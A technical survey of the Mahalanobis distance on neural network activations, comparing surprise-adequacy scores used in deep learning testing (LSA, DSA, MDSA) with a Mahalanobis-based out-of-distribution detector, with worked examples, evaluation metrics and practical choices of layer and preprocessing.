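# Mahalanobis distance on neural network activations for test adequacy and out-of-distribution detection

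## Activations, novelty scores and the Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from a cloud of points, allowing for the cloud's shape. P. C. Mahalanobis introduced it in 1936 to compare skull measurements, and statisticians have long used it to find outliers. More recently, researchers have applied it to neural networks, which compute many internal values for each input. The values for one input make up a point, and those for the training data form the cloud. A point far from the cloud suggests that the input is unlike the training data. Software testers use the distance to choose test inputs, and machine learning researchers use it to detect inputs from outside the network's intended domain.

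### What a network computes for one input

A neural network processes an input in layers of neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the layer before it into one new number, its activation. For a given input, the activations of a layer's n neurons, listed in a fixed order, form the input's activation vector at that layer. This vector is a point in n-dimensional space, so a training set of 50,000 images gives a cloud of 50,000 points.

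The two communities have different names for this list of activations. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) calls it an activation trace. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) calls it the network's features, and takes it first from the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and colleagues, 2020) compares the activations to the state values of an ordinary function while it runs.

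A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its last layer computes a raw score zₖ for each class k, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

softmaxₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax turns raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest value. These values sum to 1 for any input, even one that belongs to none of the classes, so 0.67 does not necessarily mean a 67% chance that the prediction is correct. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the largest softmax value averaged 91%. They attribute this to the exponential, which magnifies small differences between raw scores. They also found that the largest softmax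 value tends to be lower for wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs than for correct answers, so it still works as a simple detector and has remained the baseline for more elaborate scores.

### Strange inputs, wrong answers and adequate tests

Hendrycks and Gimpel treat misclassified inputs and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as separate problems. An input is misclassified if the network predicts the wrong class for it. An input is OOD if it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data.

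*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of showing an airplane to a classifier that tells cats from dogs. The airplane is OOD, and the prediction has to be wrong because neither label fits. If the classifier labels a blurry cat photo "dog", and the photo comes from the same source as the training photos, the input is misclassified without being OOD. A cartoon cat is OOD, but the classifier may still correctly label it "cat". Researchers also grade OOD inputs by how much they resemble the training data. For this classifier, a fox would be near-OOD and the airplane far-OOD.

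A test adequacy criterion is a rule for judging whether a set of tests is good enough. For ordinary programs, the usual criteria are structural. If a program has ten branches and the tests run eight, for example, branch coverage is 80%. Structural criteria don't carry over well to neural networks, because a network's behaviour comes from learned weights rather than branches in the code. An early substitute was neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a set threshold in at least one test.

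Kim, Feldt and Yoo objected that such counts reveal little about any single input. A neuron just over the threshold counts the same as one far beyond it, and an input that activates more neurons is not obviously a better test. Their alternative, surprise adequacy, scores each input by how much its activation vector differs from those of the training data, and judges a test set by the range of scores it covers. A good test input, in their words, is "sufficiently but not overtly surprising". A picture of a traffic sign may get a very high score from a classifier of animal photos, but it is a useless test. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, list two further uses for the scores: finding inputs that the training data under-represent and choosing data for retraining.

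### The distance itself

Write x for an activation vector, and x₁ to x_N for the activation vectors of N training inputs. Their mean m is the centre of the cloud:

m = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ

The covariance matrix S describes the cloud's shape:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ

S has one row and one column per neuron. Its diagonal holds the variance of each neuron's activation, and the other entries record how far pairs of neurons rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance from x to the cloud is then

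d(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m))

For a single neuron, the Mahalanobis distance is |x − m| divided by the standard deviation, which is the number of standard deviations between the activation x and the mean m. For many neurons, it uses the covariance matrix to account for correlations as well. If two neurons almost always rise together, an input that raises one and lowers the other gets a large distance, even when each activation looks normal on its own.

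The formula is easier to read along the eigenvectors of S. These are n perpendicular directions u₁ to uₙ, the axes of the ellipsoid that best fits the cloud, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the cloud's variance along uᵢ. Inverting S leaves the directions alone and turns each λᵢ into 1/λᵢ. The squared distance therefore splits into a sum with one term per direction:

d(x)² = Σᵢ (uᵢᵀ(x − m))² / λᵢ

Each term is the squared displacement along one axis divided by the variance along that axis, so directions with small variance get the largest weights. A displacement of 1 along a direction with variance 4 adds 0.25 to the squared distance, and the same displacement along a direction with variance 0.01 adds 100.

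The Mahalanobis distance deliberately gives more weight to directions along which the training inputs hardly vary. This is risky because movement along those directions is unusual by definition, but whether it signals anything important depends on the network. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) recomputed the score using only some of the directions. For one large image model, most of the detection ability came from the low-variance directions. Other models needed only a few high-variance directions, and others needed nearly all the directions.

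To illustrate the weighting, suppose the chosen layer has two neurons and the classifier has two classes. Class A's activation vectors have mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(4, 1), meaning variances of 4 and 1 along the two axes and no correlation. Class B has mean (6, 0) and covariance diag(1, 4). A's activations therefore spread more along the first axis, and B's along the second. Two new inputs have activation vectors P = (−4, 0) and Q = (0, 3).

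| Point | Euclidean distance from A | Mahalanobis distance from A |
|---|---|---|
| P = (−4, 0) | 4 | √(16/4) = 2 |
| Q = (0, 3) | 3 | √(9/1) = 3 |

P is farther from A than Q is by straight-line distance, but Q is farther by Mahalanobis distance, because A's vectors vary widely along the axis where P lies and very little along the axis where Q lies. A tester with time to label only one of the two inputs would therefore choose P using straight-line distance and Q using Mahalanobis distance. Both points are much farther from B than from A on either measure, with Mahalanobis distances from B of 10 for P and about 6.2 for Q.

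### The scores that came before it in testing

The Mahalanobis distance was not among the original surprise scores. Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed two others, LSA and DSA.

LSA, likelihood-based surprise adequacy, estimates how densely the training vectors crowd around x. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian bump K on every training vector and averages the heights of all the bumps at x. The score is the negative logarithm of that average:

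LSA(x) = −log( (1/N) Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ) )

LSA rises as the density falls, so an input in a region with few training activations has a high LSA. For classifiers, the sum includes only training inputs that the network assigns to the same class as the new input.

DSA, distance-based surprise adequacy, uses plain Euclidean distances and pays attention to the border between classes. First find xₐ, the nearest training vector with the same predicted class as x. Then, starting from xₐ, find x_b, the nearest training vector with any other predicted class. The score is the ratio of the two distances:

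DSA(x) = ‖x − xₐ‖ / ‖xₐ − x_b‖

Suppose the network assigns Q to class A, the nearest A vector is (0, 2), and the B vector nearest to (0, 2) is (4, 2). Then DSA is 1/4. The ratio grows as the distance from an input to its assigned class increases relative to the gap between the classes. DSA requires classes, so it does not apply to a network that predicts a quantity such as a steering angle.

LSA is slow because it compares every new input with every training vector. Kim and colleagues ran into this problem in 2020 with a road-scene network from Hyundai. The network labels each pixel separately, so each pixel has its own activation vector, and a single output image had 512 × 336 of them, about 172,000. Kim and colleagues replaced LSA's sum over training vectors with a score called MDSA, which needs only the vectors' mean and inverse covariance. These can be computed once and reused. MDSA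 is exactly the distance d(x) above. It is less flexible than LSA, which can fit a cloud of almost any shape, because d(x) describes an ellipsoid and can be cleanly interpreted as a likelihood only if the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution.

### Measuring whether a score works

OOD researchers mostly grade novelty scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random normal one. If three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD inputs score 3 and 5, the OOD input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairings, so AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

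A deployed detector needs a threshold, which AUROC does not take into account, so a second measure is the detection rate at a fixed acceptance rate. This is the share of OOD inputs that the detector stops when the threshold is set to let 95% of normal inputs pass. Many papers report the complement, FPR95, which *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines as the probability that an OOD input passes as normal at that setting. For example, a detector that stops 60 out of 100 OOD inputs has a detection rate of 60% and an FPR95 of 40%.

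These two measures can give very different impressions of the same detector. Lee and colleagues tested the largest-softmax-value baseline on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, with photos of house numbers as the OOD inputs. Its AUROC was 89.88%, which counts as "good" on a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel offer but call debatable. Yet its detection rate at 95% acceptance was 32.47%, so it accepted about two thirds of the house numbers. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* (2026) considers a detector strong if its detection rate is 90% or more.

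Testers usually ask how early an ordering of the test inputs reveals failures, and they measure it with APFD, the average percentage of faults detected. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, count each misclassified input as one fault. With N inputs, of which M are misclassified and sit at positions TF₁ to TF_M in the ordering, the formula in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) is

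APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + … + TF_M) / (N·M) + 1/(2N)

For ten inputs with failures at positions 1 and 3, the APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 85%. A random order gives about 50%. The highest possible APFD for M failures among N inputs is 1 − M/(2N), or 90% in this example, because only one failure can be in first position. An APFD of 80% is therefore the best possible score for a network that gets 40% of its inputs wrong, but mediocre for one that rarely errs.

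APFD looks quite unlike AUROC, but a little algebra connects them. Let e be the share of misclassified inputs, and let A be the AUROC for telling misclassified inputs from correctly classified ones. If no scores tie, then

APFD = e/2 + (1 − e)·A

In the ten-input example, e is 0.2 and A is 15/16, which gives 85% again. So the two communities use nearly the same arithmetic, but testing researchers compute APFD for wrong answers, while OOD researchers normally compute AUROC for OOD inputs.

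In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) scored detectors on both targets, using 56 versions of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained. For spotting misclassified inputs, the largest softmax value had an AUROC of 84.75%, and a detector based on nearest neighbours among the activation vectors had 63.15%. GRAM, which uses statistics of the activations from many layers, scored 50.03%, no better than chance. Yet GRAM separated correctly classified inputs from OOD ones with an AUROC of 89.67%, close to the softmax score's 90.72%. With GRAM's AUROC of 50.03% for misclassified inputs, the formula above gives an APFD of about 50% whatever the error rate, so using GRAM to order an ordinary test set would be no better than ordering it at random.

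## The two published methods and how one led to the other

Lee and colleagues published an out-of-distribution detector based on the Mahalanobis distance in July 2018, and Kim and colleagues published MDSA, a score for software testers based on the same distance, in 2020. Both methods fit means and covariances to a neural network's activation vectors on the training data, but they group those vectors differently. A high score means that an input is familiar in the detector but surprising in MDSA.

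### The OOD detector

Lee and colleagues start from an already trained classifier and leave its weights alone. They want to catch OOD inputs and also adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make the network err. Their basic recipe has five steps:

1. Run every training input through the network and record its activation vector at the penultimate layer, along with its label.
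2. For each class c, average the vectors that carry that label. This gives the class mean m_c.
3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix S from all N deviations. Every class shares this tied covariance.
4. For a new input with activation vector x, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from x to every class mean.
5. Take the smallest of these distances and put a minus sign in front of it. Accept the input if the result is above a threshold, and flag it otherwise.

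If y(i) is the label of training input i, the tied covariance and the score are

S = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − m_y(i))(xᵢ − m_y(i))ᵀ

M(x) = max over c of −(x − m_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m_c)

The highest possible score is 0, for a vector equal to a class mean. Lee and colleagues justify the tied covariance by a link between softmax classifiers and Gaussian models. Their full detector also perturbs each input slightly before scoring it and combines scores from several layers.

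Recent papers still describe the same basic steps. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives the score in the same form, and *MahaVar* (2026) describes Mahalanobis detectors in general as using class means, a shared covariance and a minimum distance.

### MDSA

Kim and colleagues had a different problem in 2020. Hyundai's road-scene network needed images in which people had labelled every pixel by hand, and they wanted to know which images could go without. Their recipe is:

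1. Choose a layer and record the activation vectors of the training data, one per pixel in the road-scene network.
2. Sort the vectors by class, such as vehicle or road marker.
3. For each class c, compute a mean m_c and a covariance matrix S_c from that class's vectors alone. Invert S_c and store the result.
4. For a new input, pick the class to compare it with.
5. Compute the Mahalanobis distance from the new vector to that class, and treat a large distance as a surprise.

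The score is therefore

MDSA(x) = √((x − m_c)ᵀ S_c⁻¹ (x − m_c))

Kim and colleagues separate the classes because they expected extremely noisy results from a single group, which would compare each pixel with every kind of pixel in the training data. For ordinary classifiers, *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023) compares each input with the class that the network predicts. It also applies MDSA to two networks that predict steering angles, where all the training vectors form one group because there are no classes. Lee and colleagues' score has no single-group version because its steps depend on labelled classes.

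### Where the recipes differ

| | OOD detector | MDSA for classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Catch OOD and adversarial inputs | Find inputs worth testing or labelling |
| Grouping of training vectors | By class | By class |
| Covariance | One tied matrix for all classes | A separate matrix for each class |
| Class used for a new input | The nearest class | The class the network predicts |
| Sign | Negative squared distance, so high means familiar | Positive distance, so high means surprising |
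| What a high value triggers | The system accepts the input | A person labels or examines the input |

The differences in sign and square root don't affect how the two scores rank inputs by strangeness, but the choice of covariance and the choice of class both can.

In the two-class example from the previous section, the choice of covariance changes which of P and Q is more unusual. Class A has covariance diag(4, 1) and class B has diag(1, 4). If the classes are equally large, the tied covariance is their average, diag(2.5, 2.5). The squared distances from A are then 16/2.5 = 6.4 for P = (−4, 0) and 9/2.5 = 3.6 for Q = (0, 3). A is the nearest class for both points, so the OOD detector scores P at −6.4 and Q at −3.6, which makes P more unusual. MDSA uses A's own covariance and scores P at 2 and Q at 3, which makes Q more unusual. Averaging has removed the difference in shape that made Q unusual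 for class A. Real classes may differ in shape much less than these two, in which case tying the covariance has little effect.

Now suppose the network wrongly assigns Q to class B. MDSA then measures the distance to B and rises from 3 to about 6.2. The OOD detector's score stays at −3.6, because A is still the nearest class. A wrong prediction can therefore raise MDSA even when the activation vector looks fairly normal. The nearest class and the predicted class should usually agree on ordinary inputs, because Lee and colleagues found that assigning each input to its nearest class was about as accurate as using the softmax output. But the inputs on which they disagree probably include some of the errors a tester is looking for.

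Because Lee and colleagues use the nearest class, they can also add a class without retraining the network. They compute the new class's mean and blend its covariance into the shared matrix with a weight of 1/(C + 1), where C is the number of existing classes. With MDSA, the network would first have to learn to predict the new class, because MDSA relies on that prediction. MDSA would then need only a mean and matrix for the new class, and the existing ones could stay the same.

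### A shared ancestor in 2017

Both methods draw on a detector of adversarial examples that Reuben Feinman and colleagues published in 2017, which applied kernel density estimation to the training activations. When Kim and colleagues introduced LSA in August 2018, they described it as an extension of that detector. They said they had added DSA, aimed their evaluation at software testing, and experimented on larger systems such as networks for self-driving cars.

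Lee and colleagues also compared their method with the 2017 detector in their experiments on adversarial examples. The only other rival in those experiments was a detector by Xingjun Ma and colleagues, which the LSA paper also cites. It estimates the local dimension of the data around an input from the input's distances to nearby training vectors. Lee and colleagues objected that both rivals used only Euclidean distance.

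The two papers of summer 2018 ran similar experiments. Each trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on 10% of the test images to tell normal images from adversarial ones by their scores, then evaluated it on the rest and reported AUROC. Both used CIFAR-10 and some of the same attacks. The LSA paper does not cite Lee and colleagues, whose paper had appeared only a month earlier.

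The first authors, Kimin Lee and Jinhan Kim, both worked at KAIST, a university in South Korea, but that does not show that they talked to each other.

### From LSA to MDSA

LSA and the OOD detector were already close relatives in 2018, because both are based on log densities. Suppose that a single large Gaussian with mean m_c and covariance S_c replaces all the small bumps that LSA places on the training vectors of a class. The negative log density is then

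−log p(x) = ½ d(x)² + ½ log det S_c + constant

where d(x) is the Mahalanobis distance to that class. Within one class, only the first term changes from input to input, so ranking inputs by distance is the same as ranking them by density. MDSA is therefore roughly LSA with one bump per class. It drops the log-determinant term, so its scores are not strictly comparable as densities between classes with different covariances. A tied covariance avoids this, because the term is then the same for every class.

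Kim and colleagues made the change for speed. They call the Mahalanobis distance "a natural choice" for summarising the training vectors, and they cite its earlier use in a 2012 method for diagnosing software defects and in Lee and colleagues' paper, which they say used it successfully to detect OOD inputs. Robert Feldt worked on both MDSA and the 2012 method, which appeared six years before the OOD detector.

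The use of Mahalanobis distance in MDSA is more accurately described as adoption than as convergence, because the MDSA paper cites Lee and colleagues, who had already applied the distance to network activations. MDSA does not use their tied covariance or nearest-class rule, and its per-class grouping comes from LSA. The citation also does not prove that the idea came from Lee and colleagues, since Feldt's earlier work may have been the source. "Convergence" fits the summer of 2018 somewhat better, when two groups built similar scores without citing each other, though both knew of Feinman's detector.

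The terminology also moved closer to that of OOD research. In 2018, Kim and colleagues defined surprise as a difference from the training data. In the 2023 journal article, Kim and colleagues propose "the degree of out-of-distribution-ness" of an input as its adequacy for testing. However, the article's 71 references omit three of the best-known OOD detectors: Lee and colleagues' detector, Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline, and ODIN, which Lee and colleagues set out to beat. For MDSA, the article refers readers to the 2020 paper.

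### A formula without its inverse

The 2023 article also contains an error that could trip up anyone who programs MDSA from it. It prints the formula as

MDSA(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ C (x − μ))

where C is the covariance matrix. The 2020 paper has the inverse of the covariance matrix in that position, which is correct. The 2023 article counts matrix inversion in its estimate of the computing cost, so this is almost certainly a misprint and not a different method.

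Without the inverse, the directions in which the training data vary most get the largest weights instead of the smallest. For class A in the example, the printed formula gives P a score of √(4 × 16) = 8 and Q a score of √(1 × 9) = 3. The correct scores are 2 and 3, so the misprint reverses the ranking. Weiss and Tonella avoided the problem by using the Mahalanobis function built into scikit-learn, a standard Python library.

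### What testers took from OOD research

Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) used OOD detectors in testing more directly in *Cats are not fish*, published the same year as MDSA. They worried that tools that generate test inputs automatically can find thousands of inputs that a network gets wrong, but that it is hard to tell what the errors mean. An error on an input that resembles the training data points to a fault in the model, while an error on an OOD input may only mean that the network never had the training data it needed.

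Berend and colleagues compared five OOD detectors and used the best one to sort the generated inputs. Some ways of generating tests tended to produce OOD inputs, and others tended to produce in-distribution inputs. The study covered 42 networks and 451 experimental configurations. Retraining that took the data distribution into account beat retraining that ignored it by up to 21.5%, but this best case is a poor guide to the typical gain. The more lasting contribution may be the distinction between in-distribution and OOD errors, because a tester who picks the inputs with the highest surprise scores could end up with many OOD errors.

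In 2021, Weiss and colleagues tested surprise adequacy itself as an OOD detector on handwritten digits. They still distinguished its purpose, which is to measure and improve a test set, from that of other OOD detectors, which try to catch unusual inputs. They also reviewed the papers that cited the original surprise adequacy paper. Of the 83 valid ones, 15 used surprise adequacy in an experiment. In describing those 15, they mention test selection, robustness, confidence calibration and a detector of adversarial inputs, but no OOD detector. The review only covers work up to January 2021.

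The two literatures come closest in research on supervisors, or runtime monitors, which monitor a network in operation and reject inputs or predictions classified as unsafe. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019) discusses surprise adequacy and ODIN together in its review of related work, a year before MDSA existed. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues use "supervisor" for any method that separates in-distribution from OOD data. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) compares 16 supervisors, including LSA and MDSA, and describes surprise adequacy as a way to detect OOD activation patterns.

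*Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that, as supervisors, surprise scores generally do slightly worse than softmax-based scores, although they work on any network, not just classifiers. They tend to catch corrupted, adversarial and invalid inputs, but they miss ambiguous inputs that resemble the training data. For example, a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 might not produce unusual activations, but the network still has a good chance of getting it wrong.

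Some researchers have moved in the other direction, from detecting OOD inputs to detecting errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a runtime monitor should be judged by how well it discards wrong predictions. In their experiments, comparing monitors on OOD detection did not identify the one that was best at catching errors. Discarding wrong predictions is close to the testers' goal of finding misclassified inputs, except that the monitor has to act while the system is running.

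### What OOD research took from testing

There is less evidence of borrowing in this direction, but Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, provide a clear case. They took the idea of coverage from software testing and built an OOD detector on it. For each neuron, they compute a state from its activation and its influence on the prediction, and then estimate how often the training data produce each state. If κ is the estimated density of a state and r is the density that counts as full coverage, the neuron's score is

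coverage = min(κ, r) / r

The detector averages this over the neurons in each layer, adds up the layer averages, and flags an input if the total is low. It treats inputs that reach uncovered states as suspicious, and these are the same inputs a tester would look for.

The method treats each neuron separately, so unlike the Mahalanobis distance it cannot detect when two neurons break their usual correlation. It still did better in Liu and colleagues' tests. On CIFAR-10 its average AUROC was 94.60%, against 89.72% for a Mahalanobis detector. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the figures were 86.98% and 69.39%.

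Liu and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues and several papers on neuron coverage, but not the surprise adequacy paper of Kim and colleagues. This is odd, because surprise adequacy was the testing idea closest to their own. It also compares a new input's activations with a density estimated from the training data. The group had testing experience too, since Lei Ma, a coauthor, had also worked on the study by Berend and colleagues. One paper is not enough to conclude that OOD researchers in general overlook surprise adequacy, but it shows that researchers who cite work from both fields can still miss the most relevant work.

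### Separate repairs

Both communities have since refined their scores, mostly starting from their own earlier methods. In OOD research, *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) rescales every activation vector to length 1 before fitting the class means and the tied covariance. *MahaVar* adds a term for how much an input's distances vary across the classes, since normal inputs tend to be much closer to one class than to the others. *ReMaD* (2026) adapts the method to large pretrained models without further training, and also starts from class means and one tied covariance.

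Testers took a different approach. Weiss and Tonella describe versions of MDSA that treat the whole training set as one group, split it by predicted class, or split it into clusters with the k-means algorithm. In every version they describe, each group has its own covariance matrix rather than a tied one. *MetaSel* (2025), a method for choosing test inputs for fine-tuned networks, includes LSA, DSA and MDSA in its experiments and still calls MDSA a recent proposal.

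Clustering and rescaling address much the same problem, that a single Gaussian may fit a group of activation vectors badly. Testers split the group into smaller ones that a Gaussian might fit better, while Müller and Hein rescale the vectors to make a shared Gaussian shape more plausible. The formulas allow a tester to do both.

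## Choosing and preparing the activations

MDSA and the OOD detector both start from an activation vector x, but a deep network produces many such vectors for the same input. The user has to pick a layer, convert its output to a fixed-length vector, and decide whether to drop some neurons or rescale the values. These choices can change the results a lot. For one image classifier discussed below, rescaling alone cut the share of OOD images that passed as normal from 58.2% to 31.3%.

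### From a layer's output to one vector

The penultimate layer of an image classifier usually outputs a single vector. Earlier layers are mostly convolutional. They apply each filter at every position in the image, so their output is a stack of F grids, or channels, each with H rows and W columns. Listing every number in the stack gives a vector of length F × H × W. For 512 channels of 4 × 4 positions, that is 8,192 neurons, and their covariance matrix would have about 67 million entries, too many to estimate well from most training sets.

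Lee and colleagues use average pooling, which replaces each channel with its mean. If a_f(h, w) is the activation of channel f at row h and column w, then

x_f = (1/(H·W)) Σ a_f(h, w)

where the sum runs over all positions. The vector in the example shrinks from 8,192 values to 512. The price is that all information about position disappears. A 2 × 2 channel with activations 8, 0, 0 and 0 has the same average as one with 2, 2, 2 and 2, so a strong response in one corner looks the same as a weak response everywhere.

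The Hyundai road-scene network needed the opposite operation. It computes a feature vector at each position on a 64 × 42 grid, predicts a class at each position, and then enlarges the class scores to the size of the full image. In 2020, Kim and colleagues wanted to sort the activation vectors by their hand-labeled classes, but each image had 172,032 pixel labels and only 2,688 vectors. They therefore modified the network to enlarge the features with its existing upsampling method, and read one vector per pixel from the enlarged layer. This gives every pixel a vector and a label but adds no information. On average, 64 pixels share one grid position, so a million pixel vectors contain far fewer than a million independent observations.

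Text raises another problem because sentences vary in length. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a separate vector for each token. In *Multimodal Surprise Adequacy Analysis of Inputs for Natural Language Processing DNN Models*, Kim and Yoo consider three tasks. Text classification needs no special treatment because the model merges the whole text into one vector before it predicts. For named entity recognition, which labels the names of people, places and organisations, they score each entity separately. For question answering, where the model selects part of a paragraph as the answer, they join the vectors of the answer's first and last tokens end to end. If each token's vector has 200 values, every answer gets a vector of 400 values, however long the answer is.

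Averaging over all the tokens would also give a fixed length, but Kim and Yoo avoided it because it can hide differences between tokens. For example, a sentence with one very odd word may have an ordinary average. Their own method ignores everything between the first and last tokens. Question answering was the hardest of the three tasks for surprise scores, but it is unclear whether the joined vector was the cause because they did not try another way of building it.

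### Which layer to read

Many detectors use activations from the deepest hidden layer, on the theory that deeper layers hold higher-level information about the input. Feinman's 2017 detector of adversarial examples relied on this assumption, which Kim and colleagues tested in 2023. They generated adversarial examples for four image classifiers and computed three scores, LSA, DSA and MDSA, at each layer. For each layer, they trained a logistic regression on 1% of the images to tell adversarial examples from originals, then measured AUROC on the other 99%. Across the three scores and 19 pairings of classifier and attack, the deepest layer had the highest AUROC in only 17 of 57 cases.

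That 30% is weak support for a universal default, but it isn't strong evidence against deep layers either. The deepest layer would sometimes rank first by chance in the handwritten-digit classifier, which has only a handful of layers, but almost never in the CIFAR-100 network, which has 44. The count also ignores margins, and a layer that comes second by a tenth of a point is still a good choice.

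Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern with OOD images. They trained a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and measured the AUROC of their Mahalanobis score at several depths. Lower layers did better than the final features on two OOD datasets, LSUN (photos of scenes) and TinyImageNet (small photos of objects), and on adversarial examples from the DeepFool attack. A likely reason is that the final features mainly keep what separates the known classes, and may have lost the textures and colours that would help identify an OOD image.

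Testers usually want to find ordinary inputs that the network gets wrong, but neither experiment compares layers on such inputs. An adversarial example or a photo from another dataset may produce unusual activations in the early layers that an ambiguous but ordinary photo does not. The best layer in these experiments may therefore not be the best one for finding errors on ordinary inputs.

### Combining layers

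Lee and colleagues avoid choosing a layer by computing a score Mₗ(x) at each layer l and adding the scores up with weights:

M(x) = Σₗ αₗ Mₗ(x)

A logistic regression learns the weights αₗ from a validation set of normal and OOD images, and it gives weights near zero to layers that don't help detection. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD images, combining the layers this way raised the share of OOD images detected from 54.51% to 91.45% when 95% of normal images were accepted. AUROC rose from 93.92% to 98.37%.

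However, the validation set contained 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset as the test, and few users will have a sample of the inputs they are worried about. Lee and colleagues also tuned their full detector, including the small perturbation it adds to each input, on adversarial examples. Detection of house numbers then fell from 96.4% to 75.8% for the same network, and from 91.9% to 41.9% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. The drop was much smaller on some other OOD sets, such as TinyImageNet, where detection with the CIFAR-10 network fell from 97.1% to 95.5%. Learned layer weights seem to be safe only when the validation data resemble the inputs that will occur in use.

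According to Müller and Hein, OOD researchers have since gone back to using only the penultimate layer. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) is an exception. Ray joins features from two depths of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 into one vector instead of adding up separate scores. The second of the network's four stages supplies 128 pooled channels, which should mostly capture texture, and the last stage supplies 512, which should mostly capture what the image shows. A small trained layer compresses the 640 values to 512. Ray then scales each vector to unit length and computes the usual nearest-class distance with a tied covariance.

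Ray also tested centre loss, an extra training term that pulls each activation vector towards the centre of its class. One might expect tight classes to make outsiders easier to spot. The OOD images were house numbers, photos from 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no close match in CIFAR-10, and random noise. The AUROCs, in percent, were:

| Version | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
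| Two stages, centre loss | 91.63 | 89.55 | 99.80 | 93.66 |
| Last stage only, centre loss | 89.88 | 89.67 | 98.57 | 92.70 |
| Two stages, no centre loss | 93.72 | 90.79 | 100.00 | 94.83 |

Comparing the first row with the second is the fair test of the second stage, because both use centre loss. Adding the earlier features improved the average by about one point. The gain came from house numbers and noise, with none on CIFAR-100. This is consistent with the idea that early layers help when an image looks different, but not when it only shows a new kind of object. At one point Ray instead compares 94.83% with 92.70%, which wrongly includes the effect of removing centre loss in the second stage's gain.

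Each row comes from a single run, and both effects are small compared with the variation between training runs. When Ray repeated the first version with five random seeds, the average AUROC ranged from 92.09% to 94.48%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. The result for the last stage alone falls inside that range. The result without centre loss is just above it, which is slightly stronger evidence that centre loss hurts, but one run is not enough to confirm it.

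A small network also computes these scores from more than the Mahalanobis distance, adding the similarity to the nearest class mean and the entropy of the prediction. Ray trained this network partly on 5,000 house-number images that the test did not reuse. According to Ray's text, leaving those images out lowered the AUROC on house numbers to 89.14%. In the results table, leaving them out raised it to 92.22%, and 89.14% is listed under CIFAR-100. The table is probably right, because its figures match the reported average.

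### Dropping neurons that barely vary

Before computing a surprise score, testers often remove neurons whose activation variance over the training inputs is below a threshold. Kim and colleagues used this filter for LSA because kernel density estimation can fail when some neurons hardly vary. Their default threshold is 0.00001.

The case for filtering is weaker with the Mahalanobis distance, which already corrects for each neuron's scale. Multiplying one neuron's activations by 1,000 multiplies its variance by a million but leaves d(x) unchanged. A fixed threshold could therefore remove a useful neuron just because its activations are small numbers. But a neuron that never varies makes the covariance matrix impossible to invert, and one that varies in only a few training inputs gets a very large weight based on very little data.

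In 2023 Kim and colleagues tried several thresholds on all three scores. For MDSA on the classifier of handwritten digits, with a layer of 128 neurons, the AUROCs for detecting five kinds of adversarial example were:

| Threshold | Neurons kept | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 82.64 | 81.81 | 93.48 | 95.41 | 85.85 |
| 0.0001 | 111 | 82.85 | 81.44 | 93.59 | 95.35 | 86.15 |
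| 0.001 | 70 | 86.06 | 82.78 | 94.19 | 95.46 | 90.07 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 81.97 | 73.12 | 82.90 | 79.88 | 32.10 |

Dropping 17 neurons made almost no difference, and dropping 58 helped against every attack, by up to 4.2 points. With only four neurons left, the score became useless against the C&W attack but did surprisingly well against the others.

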